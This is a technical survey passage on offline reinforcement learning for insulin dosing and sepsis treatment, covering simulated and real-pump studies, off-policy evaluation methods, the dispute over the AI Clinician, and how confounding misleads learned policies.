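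| Method | Dose at 220 mg/dL | Value passed to the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4 units | −100 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.6 units | none |
| BCQ, exact version | 2 units | −300 |
| TD3+BC | 1.7 units | −326 |
| CQL | 2 units | −370 |
| IQL | 2 units, 76% of the time | −341 |

### The limits of pessimism

Researchers call a method *pessimistic* when it avoids relying on estimates that the records do not support. In the example, pessimism prevents the fatal dose, but it would not correct an error in the −300 for two units. Suppose this person often took two units just before a snack and forgot to log the snack. The records would then show glucose falling less than the insulin alone would make it fall, and the learner would overrate two units at bedtime. Pessimism guards against choices with too little data, and two units are common in the records, so none of the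 methods could detect that the snacks had affected the recorded outcomes.

It also does not limit the harm to any one patient, because a value is an average, like the expected cost in constrained training. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee also applies to an average, and it requires a penalty that depends on constants nobody knows for a real patient.

The policy can also reach unfamiliar states once it is in use. Each dose that differs slightly from the controller's changes the person's glucose slightly, and after several hours the person may be in a state that the records don't cover. This may explain a finding by Fujimoto and Gu, who ran each trained policy ten times and compared its worst run with its average. Policies trained online were consistent, but all the offline methods, including TD3+BC, sometimes did very badly despite a reasonable average. Results also depended on exactly when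 training stopped.

### Offline learning on 30 virtual patients

The main test of these methods for insulin, by Emerson and colleagues, used the 30 virtual patients in simglucose. The learner set only basal insulin, while a standard calculator gave the mealtime boluses. For each patient, a PID controller produced 100,000 records, or about 208 days of data. Emerson and colleagues tuned this controller for each patient by searching for the settings with the highest reward over ten days, then added slowly drifting random noise to its basal doses and a 10% error to the carbohydrate counts.

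They trained BCQ, CQL and TD3+BC three times per patient and tested each trained policy in three runs of ten days. They kept the algorithms' original settings because tuning them would have meant testing policies on the patient. For comparison, they also tested the PID controller and the final weights of an online learner based on Fox and colleagues' method.

| Controller | Time in range | Time below range | Runs ending in failure |
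|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Tuned PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Online learner | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3+BC increased time in range by 3.7 percentage points over PID, or about 53 minutes a day, and slightly reduced the time with low glucose. BCQ gained a little more time in range but more than doubled the time below it. CQL did worse than the controller it had learned from and left glucose above 180 mg/dL for almost 44% of the time.

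A failure here means glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. Three training runs and three tests for each of 30 patients make 270 test runs, or just over seven years of simulated treatment. None of the 270 runs failed, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1% per run, so rare failures cannot be ruled out.

The results varied considerably with age. The table gives time in range, with time below range in brackets:

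| Controller | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 70.0% (0.1%) | 62.0% (0.1%) | 60.1% (0.3%) |
| BCQ | 72.6% (0.1%) | 64.9% (1.6%) | 56.9% (1.2%) |
| CQL | 62.5% (0.0%) | 56.1% (0.1%) | 44.2% (0.3%) |
| Tuned PID | 65.8% (0.0%) | 60.6% (0.1%) | 54.2% (1.7%) |
| Online learner | 42.5% (5.1%) | 25.9% (2.7%) | 37.3% (4.0%) |

Children benefited most from TD3+BC, spending nearly six percentage points more time in range and about 20 fewer minutes a day with low glucose than under PID. Their glucose is harder to control because a small dose has a large effect. Adolescents gained only 1.4 points. The online learner failed in 6.6% of runs for adults, 13.3% for adolescents and 20% for children. Averaging the three equally sized age groups does not quite reproduce the overall figures (for TD3+BC, it gives 64.0% rather than 65.3%), but the gap between TD3+BC and PID is almost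 the same either way.

### How fair the comparison was

The 30-point gap between TD3+BC and the online learner overstates the advantage of learning offline. Emerson and colleagues tested the final version of a single, unstable online learner, whereas Fox and colleagues had got good results by keeping a safe earlier version. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap a good deal. The description of training also suggests that the online learner had the same 208 days of experience as the others, although Emerson and colleagues say that Fox and colleagues' method needs 7,000 days.

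The comparison with PID is more useful, though it was not quite equal either. TD3+BC received an estimate of the carbohydrate still to be absorbed, which indicates a coming rise in glucose, while the PID controller received only glucose readings. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the gain.

The records also came from a kind of exploration. A PID controller without noise always responds to the same readings and past errors with the same dose, so its records offer few chances to compare doses, and the added noise provided more. Collecting these records from real patients would have meant randomly altering their basal doses for 208 days. These changes were probably much milder than an untrained online learner's doses, but they were still experiments. Tuning the controller also involved trial and error, since the search ran different settings on each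 patient and kept the best.

The study shows that a learner can improve on a good controller after mild, supervised exploration, but not that ordinary pump records contain enough variation for a learner to do the same.

### Less data and worse data

Emerson and colleagues then varied the amount of training data for TD3+BC. With 10,000 records, or about three weeks of data, it controlled glucose poorly. With 50,000, or roughly 100 days, it outperformed PID. Training on more than 1,000 days gave a gain of 2.2 points, so data beyond the standard 208 days did not clearly help. A hundred days is a realistic amount to collect from a pump user, and far less than online methods have needed.

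The quality of the controller that produced the records mattered much more. Emerson and colleagues replaced the best PID settings with those ranked 10th and 20th in their search. When trained on the 20th-ranked controller's records, TD3+BC spent 3.9 percentage points more time in range than that controller and 4.7 points less time below range. But compared with TD3+BC trained on the best controller's records, it spent 13.2 points less time in range and 8.1 points more below it. If the version trained on the best records stayed near 0.2% of time below range, this one was at about 8%, twice the usual limit for adults, so an offline learner can improve on a bad controller and still be unsafe.

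Gaps in the sensor data also reduced performance. When the sensor failed once or twice a day for up to 30 minutes, TD3+BC's time in range fell by as much as 7.3 points, a large loss for at most about an hour of missing readings a day. It still beat PID by at least 2.8 points. Emerson and colleagues had filled each gap with the target value of 144 mg/dL so that the PID controller would not react to it, and TD3+BC could not distinguish these invented readings from real ones. Marking the gaps as missing might solve much of the problem.

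TD3+BC performed better than PID when patients misjudged their carbohydrate intake. When they overestimated it by 40% on average, and so took mealtime boluses that were too large, they spent 0.6 percentage points less time below range under TD3+BC. Time in range rose under both controllers as the overestimates grew, because the extra insulin reduced the peaks after meals. This suggests that the normal boluses were somewhat small.

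In further tests, TD3+BC stayed at least 3.7 points ahead of PID in time in range when mealtimes varied, and at least 5.9 points ahead when pressure on the sensor caused false low readings. With perfectly regular meals, its lead grew to 6.4 points, but time below range was 0.2 points higher than under PID. Emerson and colleagues suspect that the regular routine left too little variety in the training data.

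### Records from real pumps

Researchers can add as much noise as they want to a virtual patient's records. Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, criticize Emerson and colleagues on this point and argue that results from noisy simulated records may not carry over to real ones. They work at Diabeloop, which sells a closed-loop insulin system, and they trained the same three methods on 6.9 million records from 100 of its users, with an average of 284 days per user.

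Users introduced some variation into these doses, though nobody had added random noise. They changed 1.4% of the boluses that the system suggested, gave another 1.4% on their own initiative, and could adjust some of the system's settings. Beolet and colleagues expect this variation to help the learner, though they did not test it. It may be less useful than random noise, because people usually have a reason for overriding a pump and the records seldom include that reason.

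The learned policy could set an insulin rate of up to 10 units an hour. A standard calculator handled announced meals, and a safety rule stopped all insulin when a forecast showed a risk of low glucose. In a simulator, TD3+BC kept glucose in range 74.4% of the time and below range 2.7% of the time, compared with 69.9% and 3.6% for the existing system. BCQ's results were close to those of the existing system. TD3+BC made glucose more variable, with a coefficient of variation of 36.9%. Beolet and colleagues call this acceptable, but it exceeds the 36% limit they list as the clinical target.

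CQL had the worst result, with 57.8% in range and 9.9% below, even with the safety rule. In Emerson and colleagues' tests, it had caused the least low glucose of any method. The "conservative" in its name refers to its value estimates, not the size of its doses. A method can assign low values to every unfamiliar action and still give too much insulin.

TD3+BC also did better than the existing system when simulated users announced no meals. Time in range was 8 points higher and time below range was 6.1 points lower. These are the strongest results for offline learning from real pump records, but Beolet and colleagues used a simulator to judge the trained policies and apparently also to choose the reward and other settings.

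They adapted the policy to 25 more users without the simulator, using about three months of each person's data. Estimates from the users' own records suggested that time in range would rise by an average of one percentage point. The largest estimated gain, from 38% to 50%, was for the user with the worst glucose control. No one received insulin doses chosen by the adapted policies.

### Hospital records and daily advice

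In intensive care, the behaviour policy combines the decisions of many clinicians, which vary more than those of a single controller. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) contains 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive-care patients from an American hospital database. At each glucose measurement, the learner can leave the infusion unchanged, stop it, or change it by up to 5 units an hour. Frost and Harris removed recorded changes above 5.5 units an hour, which limits both the training data and the learned policy to moderate changes.

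A cloned policy reproduced the clinicians' choices fairly well, with an average dose error of 0.6 units an hour. IQL and CQL scored higher than the clinicians, but these scores were only estimates from the same database. Frost and Harris offer the results as a baseline for other researchers and warn that such estimates can fail to show that a policy is harmful.

*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) applies offline learning to advice for people with type 1 diabetes. Once an hour, its system can recommend a bolus, a snack or nothing. A combination of CQL and behavioural cloning kept predicted glucose in range 85.5% of the time, averaged over 25 people. This result is not comparable with the 65.3% for TD3+BC, because *GUIDE* tested its policy on a neural network that predicts each person's glucose, and assumed that people follow every recommendation.

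The network learned from the person's past insulin and food, so its forecasts are least reliable for unusual combinations of the two. A policy can exploit errors in these forecasts, as it can with any simulator. The errors could be serious because the smallest bolus the system can recommend is two units, enough to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL in someone with a correction factor of 50. The learned policy resembled people's usual behavior fairly closely, which makes large errors less likely.

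### Learning what a patient prefers

A standard reward applies the same preferences to every patient, although some might accept a few mild glucose lows to spend less time with high glucose. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, present PAINT, which learns such preferences from a line the patient draws under old glucose charts, higher where the treatment was closer to the goal. A neural network learns to predict this line and then scores the rest of the records.

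PAINT first trains a TD3+BC policy on the usual glucose risk. It then trains a second policy on the patient's scores and keeps it close to the first:

maximize E[λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − π₀(s))²]

Here π₀ is the first policy, and Q now reflects the patient's preferences. The patient sets λ with a slider, and a higher setting gives those preferences more weight. The paper calls the first policy "verifiably safe", which is too strong, because that policy was learned and has no guarantee of safety beyond its results in simulation.

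The tests used three virtual patients, one from each age group, and mathematical functions generated the lines that real people would have drawn. PAINT met common goals, such as more time in range or less variable glucose, and glucose risk averaged 15% lower than with an adjustable PID controller. About two days of marked data were enough. PAINT worked almost as well when 80% of the marks were the reverse of what the patient wanted, and its performance deteriorated significantly only when all the marks were reversed.

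This robustness protects a patient who marks the chart carelessly. But if reversing most of the marks changes so little, the marks cannot have much influence, and the original controller and the first policy probably determine most of the behavior. PAINT might therefore adjust little for a patient who wants something very different from what the controller usually does.

In one test, the simulated patient's marks rewarded extra insulin in the two hours before regular meals, so that it would already be working when the patient ate. PAINT instead gave more insulin after meals. Time in range after meals still improved, from 33% to 44%, but PAINT didn't make the requested change, probably because the PID controller's doses had varied only half as much before meals as after them, so the records contained few examples of it.

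## Estimating a policy's value from past records

An offline learner estimates how well its policy will perform, but that estimate is a poor safety test. The learner chose the policy because its estimate was high, so any error that raised the estimate also made the policy more likely to be chosen. Testing the policy on patients would measure its performance directly, but would expose them to the risk that offline learning is meant to avoid. Researchers therefore use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a policy's value from records of patients treated under a different policy, preferably patients whose records were not used in training.

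### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* relies on patients who happened to receive the treatment that the new policy would have chosen. It gives each record a weight w and averages the weighted returns:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

estimated value = (1/N) · Σ w · R

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action, and π_b(a|s) is the probability that the behaviour policy took it. T is the number of decisions in a record, N the number of records, and R a record's return. A record gets a large weight when it contains actions that the new policy favors but clinicians seldom took, because it represents many similar patients for whom clinicians chose other actions.

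In the earlier example, a person's glucose is 220 mg/dL with no active insulin. The controller gave no insulin at 70% of such moments, for a return of −500, and two units at 30%, for a return of −300. It never gave four units, whose true value is −2,000. To evaluate the policy "always give two units" from 100 of these moments, importance sampling gives the 70 records without insulin a weight of zero and the other 30 a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.33. The estimate is correct, at 30 × (1/0.3) × (−300) / 100 = −300.

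The method is unbiased, meaning right on average over many datasets, but only if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy would take. The policy "always give four units" fails this condition. No record matches it, so every weight is zero and the estimate is zero. Because rewards in this scheme are never positive, a potentially fatal dose gets the best possible score.

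The weights also require the behaviour policy's probabilities. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a paper on sepsis treatment, points out that these are known for a simulated controller but not for human clinicians. Researchers have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities from the records, and small errors multiply with each decision. If clinicians choose an action 50% of the time but the estimate is 45%, the weight is 2.9 times too large after ten such decisions.

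### Five patients out of 5,000

The more decisions a treatment involves, the fewer records are usable. Suppose 5,000 patients each had ten treatment decisions, and at each one the clinicians chose the new policy's action half the time. The chance of matching all ten times is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about five records are usable. Each of these has a weight of 1,024, and the rest have a weight of zero.

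The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

With five weights of 1,024 and the rest at zero, the effective sample size is (5 × 1,024)² / (5 × 1,024²) = 5. If all 5,000 weights were equal, it would be 5,000. If one of the five records had ten times the weight of each of the other four, it would drop to 1.9, and that patient's outcome would largely decide the result. Even with five equal weights and a true survival rate of 80%, the standard error is 18 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for 5,000 patients.

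*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) explains that the effective sample size depends on both the new policy and the data. If clinicians matched the policy 90% of the time, about 1,740 of the 5,000 records would remain. An insulin pump that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so even at 99% agreement, only 5.5% of one-day records would match the policy at every decision. Importance sampling is therefore most useful for short treatments and policies that closely resemble past practice.

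*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a stroke study, evaluates a policy trained with CQL for drugs that prevent blood clots. The test records covered 44,894 patients, but after weighting, the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of that number. The study cites 10% as a common minimum. The largest single weight was about 10¹⁵.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

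estimated value = Σ w · R / Σ w

Suppose survival scores 100 in the ten-decision example, and every patient whose record matches the policy survives. The ordinary estimate would be 61 if three records happened to match and 164 if eight did, although no policy can score above 100. The weighted estimate would be 100 in both cases. It always stays within the range of observed returns, but it is biased in small samples. If only one record matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

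Two other adjustments help somewhat. *Per-decision* importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it, which reduces noise when rewards arrive throughout treatment, but not when the only reward is survival at the end. Capping the weights stops one patient from dominating the estimate, but introduces bias because the capped records count for less than they should.

### Predicting outcomes with a model

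*Fitted Q-evaluation* does not need records that match the new policy from start to finish. It trains a Q-function for the policy π under test by repeatedly fitting

Q(s, a) to the target r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

and then averages Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the patients' first states. Q-learning would use the highest-valued dose in the next state, whereas fitted Q-evaluation uses the dose that π would give, so it does not search for overrated doses. Every recorded step contributes, which makes the estimates much steadier than those of importance sampling.

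But the network's value for any dose missing from the records is still a guess, so for "always give four units" it can return the same wrong −100 as ordinary Q-learning. An evaluator that uses the same kind of network as the learner is likely to make the same mistakes.

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with weighted records. For a single decision, the estimate is the average of

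Q(s, π(s)) + w · (R − Q(s, a))

Suppose the model predicts −350 for two units, when the correct value is −300. Outcomes in the 30 matching records were 50 points better than predicted, and with weights of 3.33 these differences raise the average by 50, to the correct −300. If the model is already right, the corrections average zero even when the weights are wrong. The estimate is correct if either the model or the weights are correct. If both are wrong, part of the error remains. For instance, if researchers mistakenly think the controller gave two units half the time, the weights fall to 2, the correction falls to 30, and the estimate is −320.

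For a series of decisions, the method works backwards from the end of each record:

V_t = Q(s_t, π(s_t)) + ρ_t · (r_t + γ · V_{t+1} − Q(s_t, a_t))

Here ρ_t is the weight for decision t alone. These weights still multiply along the record, so the method remains sensitive to a small effective sample size, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes. And when no record matches, nothing corrects the model:

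| Method | Always two units | Always four units |
|---|---|---|
| True value | −300 | −2,000 |
| Importance sampling | −300 | 0 |
| Weighted importance sampling | −300 | no estimate |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | −300 | −100 |
| Doubly robust | −300 | −100 |

Researchers often compare several estimators. In the stroke study, the doubly robust and fitted Q estimates differed by 0.055 even with the weights capped at 10, which exceeded the study's limit of 0.02. Such a gap is a good reason to distrust the estimates. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, and Zhao treats it only as a diagnostic because the estimators share assumptions. For the four-unit policy, for example, the last two methods agree exactly, but both are wrong by 1,900 points.

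### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over these estimates concerns sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy for giving intravenous fluids and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. They drew mainly on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps, grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states, and sorted treatment into 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.

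They counted how often each treatment led from one state to another in 80% of these admissions, ignoring transitions seen fewer than five times. They then computed the policy with the highest expected return, where surviving 90 days scored +100 and death scored −100. They repeated this with 500 different groupings of patients into states. Finally, they used weighted importance sampling on the remaining 20% of admissions to estimate each policy's value, and chose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound.

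On 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for this policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the clinicians gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the policy's value was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians", but they called for clinical trials.

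The estimated gain is implausibly large. Each four-hour step discounts the reward by 1%, so a survivor with the full 18 steps scores 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3. Hospital mortality in the second database was 16.4%. If every record had 18 steps, the clinicians' average would be (0.836 − 0.164) × 84.3 = 56.6, almost exactly the reported figure. By the same arithmetic, a value of 84.5 would mean that almost no patients die. Survivors with shorter records score slightly more, so the value is compatible with a few deaths, but better doses of fluid and vasopressors could not plausibly save nearly everyone. It is more likely that survivors' records received almost all the weight in the estimate.

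Komorowski and colleagues avoided giving records a weight of zero by having the policy take its recommended action 99% of the time and spreading the other 1% over the remaining actions. A record in which clinicians departed from the policy once therefore still counts, but very little. If clinicians had a 50% chance of giving the recommended treatment and a 10% chance of giving the one they actually gave, that single disagreement makes the record's weight about 475 times smaller than if they had followed the recommendation.

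### The critics and the reply

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), by Omer Gottesman and colleagues, had given a general warning a few months earlier. It describes importance sampling as picking out the records that match the new policy. The researchers tried four modern variants on sepsis data, including two doubly robust ones, and called all of them unreliable for that problem. Three of the co-authors had also helped create the AI Clinician.

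Jeter, Josef and colleagues made the most direct criticism in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They pointed out that the original paper's baseline policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy in most of the 500 models. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so the records that match a no-drug policy come mostly from patients well enough to do without the drugs, and patients who received drugs and died hardly count in the estimate.

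Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI policy could benefit in the same way. If it departs from the clinicians' choices in the hardest cases, the deaths in those cases lose their weight in the estimate. They also rebuilt the method with one-hour steps, using records from 5,366 patients who had received both drugs, 40% of whom died. The best rebuilt policy had an estimated value equivalent to 30% mortality. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours when the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target.

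Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied, fairly, that the rebuilt policy was a different model trained on a different group of patients, and that one example proves little. The patient's clinicians in that example had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. The reply also notes that trials of different blood-pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, so missing the target does not prove the treatment was bad. Importance weights were used only to choose among 500 finished policies, although Jeter and colleagues suggest that they shaped the AI Clinician's training.

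The defense of the estimate itself is less convincing. Komorowski and colleagues agree that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients, but say that the AI policy's estimate cannot have the same bias because the policy recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave. But a policy can recommend plenty of vasopressors and still mostly match the treatment of patients who survived. If an estimator rates giving no drugs above the care clinicians gave, there is little reason to trust its ranking of a third policy.

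They also report that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This restriction improves safety by excluding bizarre doses, but it does little for the evaluation, because at 5% agreement only one record in 400 matches the policy for two decisions in a row. In a further check, their model predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the clinicians' own treatment, against an actual 22.5%, but this is weak evidence of what would happen under the AI policy.

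The link between low mortality and doses that match the recommendations is weak evidence too. Very sick patients tend to receive large and changing doses, which are more likely to differ from any recommendation. The reply itself points out that averaging hides differences, since a patient who received a liter too much and later a liter too little counts as a match.

Komorowski and colleagues stressed that their system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use on patients. The critics gave good reasons to think that no one could tell from the estimate whether the policy was helpful or harmful, though they did not show that it would do harm.

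### Checking the estimates in simulated care

Hospital records don't show how the patients would have fared under a new policy, so nobody can check an estimate of the policy's value against the truth. A simulator makes this check possible. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) generates eight fictional diseases at random. The learner cannot see a simulated patient's disease state, but it observes symptoms and chooses among 16 treatments, aiming for remission.

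For each disease, Hargrave and colleagues simulated a randomized trial with 131,072 patients for training and held out records of another 131,072 for evaluation. They trained seven learners four times on each disease, giving 32 policies per learner. They estimated each policy's value from the held-out records and compared it with the policy's actual average return on 1,000 new patients. Four of the five estimators were forms of importance sampling, and the fifth was a regression model that predicted returns.

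The highest possible return is 100, and a policy imitating standard care averaged 39.3. The table covers four of the learners. "Error" is the root-mean-square difference between estimated and true returns, and each correlation is calculated across one learner's 32 policies.

| Learner | True return | Error, weighted importance sampling | Correlation | Error, regression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
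| Behavioural cloning | 18.5 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 12.3 | 0.47 |
| TD3+BC | 52.3 | 36.2 | 0.12 | 50.6 | 0.71 |
| IQL | 72.5 | 35.0 | 0.25 | 46.9 | 0.44 |
| CQL | 78.0 | 10.7 | −0.33 | 106.4 | 0.15 |

The estimates were good only for behavioural cloning and for AWAC, another learner that stays close to the recorded treatments. Both learners averaged less than half the return of standard care. The value of the learners that beat standard care was hard to estimate. Many estimates exceeded the maximum of 100, including the regression estimate for every CQL policy.

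The correlations make some of the results look worse than they are. CQL did about equally well on all eight diseases, with average returns between 75.6 and 80.0, so there were only small differences to detect. An error of 10.7 is also small enough to show that CQL beats standard care. TD3+BC's average return, however, ranged from 10.6 on one disease to 71.3 on another, and weighted importance sampling still hardly distinguished the good policies from the bad.

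These conditions were in some ways easier than real ones. Treatment was randomized, episodes were short, and the largest real trial of this type had 2,876 patients. Hargrave and colleagues expect other estimators to have similar problems but did not test fitted Q-evaluation or doubly robust estimation.

### Better results in simulated diabetes

Zhu and colleagues got a more encouraging result in 2023, when they trained TD3+BC on records from 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents in the UVA/Padova simulator and estimated its value with fitted Q-evaluation. The estimates had high rank correlations with the actual values.

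This is compatible with the EpiCare results because a rank correlation compares only the order of the policies. If three policies have true values of 60, 70 and 80 and estimates of 110, 120 and 130, the rank correlation is perfect, although every estimate is 50 points too high. The estimators also differed, since the regression in EpiCare is a simpler method than fitted Q-evaluation.

The glucose task was probably also easier. Glucose readings arrive every few minutes and show much of what matters for the next dose, while EpiCare hides the disease state and gives its largest rewards at the end of an episode. The cloning term in TD3+BC did not prevent large errors in EpiCare, but it is easier to extrapolate to a small change in basal insulin than to a different treatment.

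A correct ranking helps researchers choose between candidates, but it doesn't show that the best candidate is better than current care. Researchers can measure the value of current care directly, so an error that inflates the estimates for all the candidates favors them in this comparison. If current care is worth 75 in the example, even the policy worth 60 appears to beat it.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to records from 12 real people with type 1 diabetes, and the estimated value rose for all 12. The simulator results make this more believable, but the estimates could not be checked against a true value. Even in the simulator, good rankings are not guaranteed. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found, partly in the same simulator, that standard estimates can fail to show a drop in performance caused by grouping records into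 fixed time intervals.

### Insulin after heart surgery

In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) supplemented such estimates with other evidence. Their system, GLUCOSE, recommends an hourly insulin dose of up to 10 units on the first day after heart surgery. It combines CQL with a network that predicts the whole range of possible returns, not just the average. They trained it on 5,228 patients from one hospital, then tested it on 920 others from the same hospital and 649 from a multi-hospital database.

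| Test group | GLUCOSE, estimated return | Clinicians' return |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital (920 patients) | 0.00 | −1.29 |
| Other hospitals (649 patients) | −0.63 | −1.02 |

The GLUCOSE figures come from fitted Q-evaluation. Importance sampling would have been unworkable because too few records would match the policy's recommendations. In the first test group, clinicians gave exactly the recommended dose in 27.3% of hours. At that rate, the chance of matching it for 24 hours in a row is about 3 in 100 trillion.

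The reward explains some of the gain. It is highest, at 0.2 an hour, for glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL, a recommended range for critically ill patients. At 110 mg/dL it is −0.31, although the study defines good control as 70 to 180. A policy can therefore raise its return by letting glucose rise from 110 to 140, without increasing time in the 70–180 range. On average, GLUCOSE did recommend less insulin than clinicians gave when glucose was below 180. The discount factor was 0.67 per hour, so if the estimate starts from each patient's first hour, as is usual, the first six hours make up about 91% of its weight.

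The estimated advantage also appeared in the test on other hospitals' patients, although it shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. Both results are fitted Q estimates, so a flaw in that method could affect both. Desman and colleagues also had to leave out 4,838 patients because their records did not give exact doses of insulin or of drugs that support the circulation. That left 649 patients, about one in eight of those otherwise eligible. GLUCOSE recommended similar doses for the excluded patients, but that does not show whether those doses would have worked.

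Patients spent the most time in range when their actual doses were close to the recommended ones. As with the AI Clinician, this may only be because the two match more often in patients whose glucose is easy to control.

The clinician review is more useful because it doesn't depend on a Q-function. Two experienced endocrinologists chose hourly doses for 20 patients using the full record, including later glucose readings. GLUCOSE used only the information available at each hour. Its doses differed from theirs by an average of 0.90 units in the first test group and 1.90 in the second, compared with 1.97 and 2.24 for the doses patients actually received. Six other clinicians also chose doses with hindsight, and GLUCOSE's doses were about as close to the endocrinologists' doses as theirs were.

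Two senior intensive-care doctors then rated all the dosing plans without knowing their source. They rated GLUCOSE's plans as good as or better than those of every group of clinicians on safety, effectiveness and acceptability. This is good evidence that its doses usually look sensible to specialists. The ratings cannot show how patients would have responded, and 20 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. Desman and colleagues propose first running GLUCOSE silently alongside normal care, then testing it in a clinical trial.

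### Choosing settings without testing on patients

Every offline method has settings that researchers must choose, such as the strength of CQL's penalty or the length of training. With a simulator, they can test the policy each setting produces and keep the best, but with only patient records they have to compare the policies by off-policy evaluation. If the estimator is unreliable, they may choose a bad policy even when training also produced a good one.

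Trying more policies makes the best-looking one more overrated, as it does with simulated scores. If the errors are independent, the best-looking of 500 equally good policies is overrated by about three standard deviations on average. Komorowski and colleagues reported that their best policy's lower confidence bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound "provided that enough models were built". But that can happen even if none of the models is better than the clinicians. When they kept the chosen policy fixed and varied their estimate of the clinicians' behavior, its lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

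Desman and colleagues trained 200 models, then used the same 920 patients to choose the best one and to report its results. The confidence interval for its return was narrow, from −0.07 to 0.06. If the estimates varied only because of which patients were sampled, picking the highest estimate among 200 equally good policies would inflate it by about 0.09, far less than the reported gain of 1.29. But the interval leaves out errors in the fitted Q-function, which could be much larger and differ from policy to policy. Both groups also tested their chosen policy on new patients, which removes the bias from choosing and evaluating it on the same sample but not any error that the estimator makes in every sample.

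EpiCare shows how much settings can matter. Hargrave and colleagues tuned their learners by running them in the simulator. The best discount factor they tried for CQL was zero, which ignores all later rewards. IQL's performance peaked and then declined with further training, and the best time to stop was almost proportional to the number of training records. Researchers with only the records could not have seen that peak, and the estimates for IQL were too weakly correlated with the truth to have helped much in finding it.

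Emerson and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping published settings, and Beolet and colleagues avoided it by tuning in a simulator. When researchers must rely on records, Zhao recommends reporting several estimators, the effective sample size, and simple clinical baselines. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) criticize many studies for lacking such baselines and using inconsistent measures of success. A baseline known to be bad is especially useful because it tests the estimator as well as the policy. The no-drug policy provided this test for sepsis, and researchers can run the same check before using an estimator to choose between versions of their own policy.

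## How timing and hidden causes in medical records mislead the learner

Even an estimate based on thousands of matching records can be wrong about whether a treatment helps. Clinicians often choose treatments for reasons missing from the records, and researchers usually change the timing of events when they prepare records for training. Either problem can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

### Sicker patients get stronger treatment

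*Confounding* occurs when the same factor influences both which treatment patients receive and how they fare. In intensive care, the most obvious such factor is how ill the patient is. Suppose a hospital has treated 12,000 sepsis patients with either a low or a high dose of a vasopressor. Doctors gave the high dose to a third of the less ill patients and to two thirds of the severely ill ones, and otherwise chose at random:

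| Patients | Deaths on low dose | Deaths on high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |
| Severely ill | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,600 of 4,000 (40%) |
| All | 1,400 of 6,000 (23.3%) | 1,700 of 6,000 (28.3%) |

The high dose reduces deaths in both groups. In the bottom row it appears to increase them by five percentage points, because most of the patients who received it were severely ill. A learner with data on severity can compare similar patients and reach the right answer. Without that data it has only the bottom row, and it will learn to give everyone the low dose:

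| Policy | Deaths estimated without severity | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own choices | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Always low dose | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| Always high dose | 28.3% | 22.5% |

The learned policy appears to reduce deaths by a tenth but would increase them by about 16%. Importance sampling would give the same wrong figure of 23.3%, since it can only adjust for what the records contain.

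Real intensive-care records include many measures of severity, so the errors are usually less crude. But in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out that clinicians also rely on what they see and what patients tell them, which seldom reaches the record in usable form. Emergency patients often arrive without any medical history on file. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and the first antibiotics, and it also makes death more likely.

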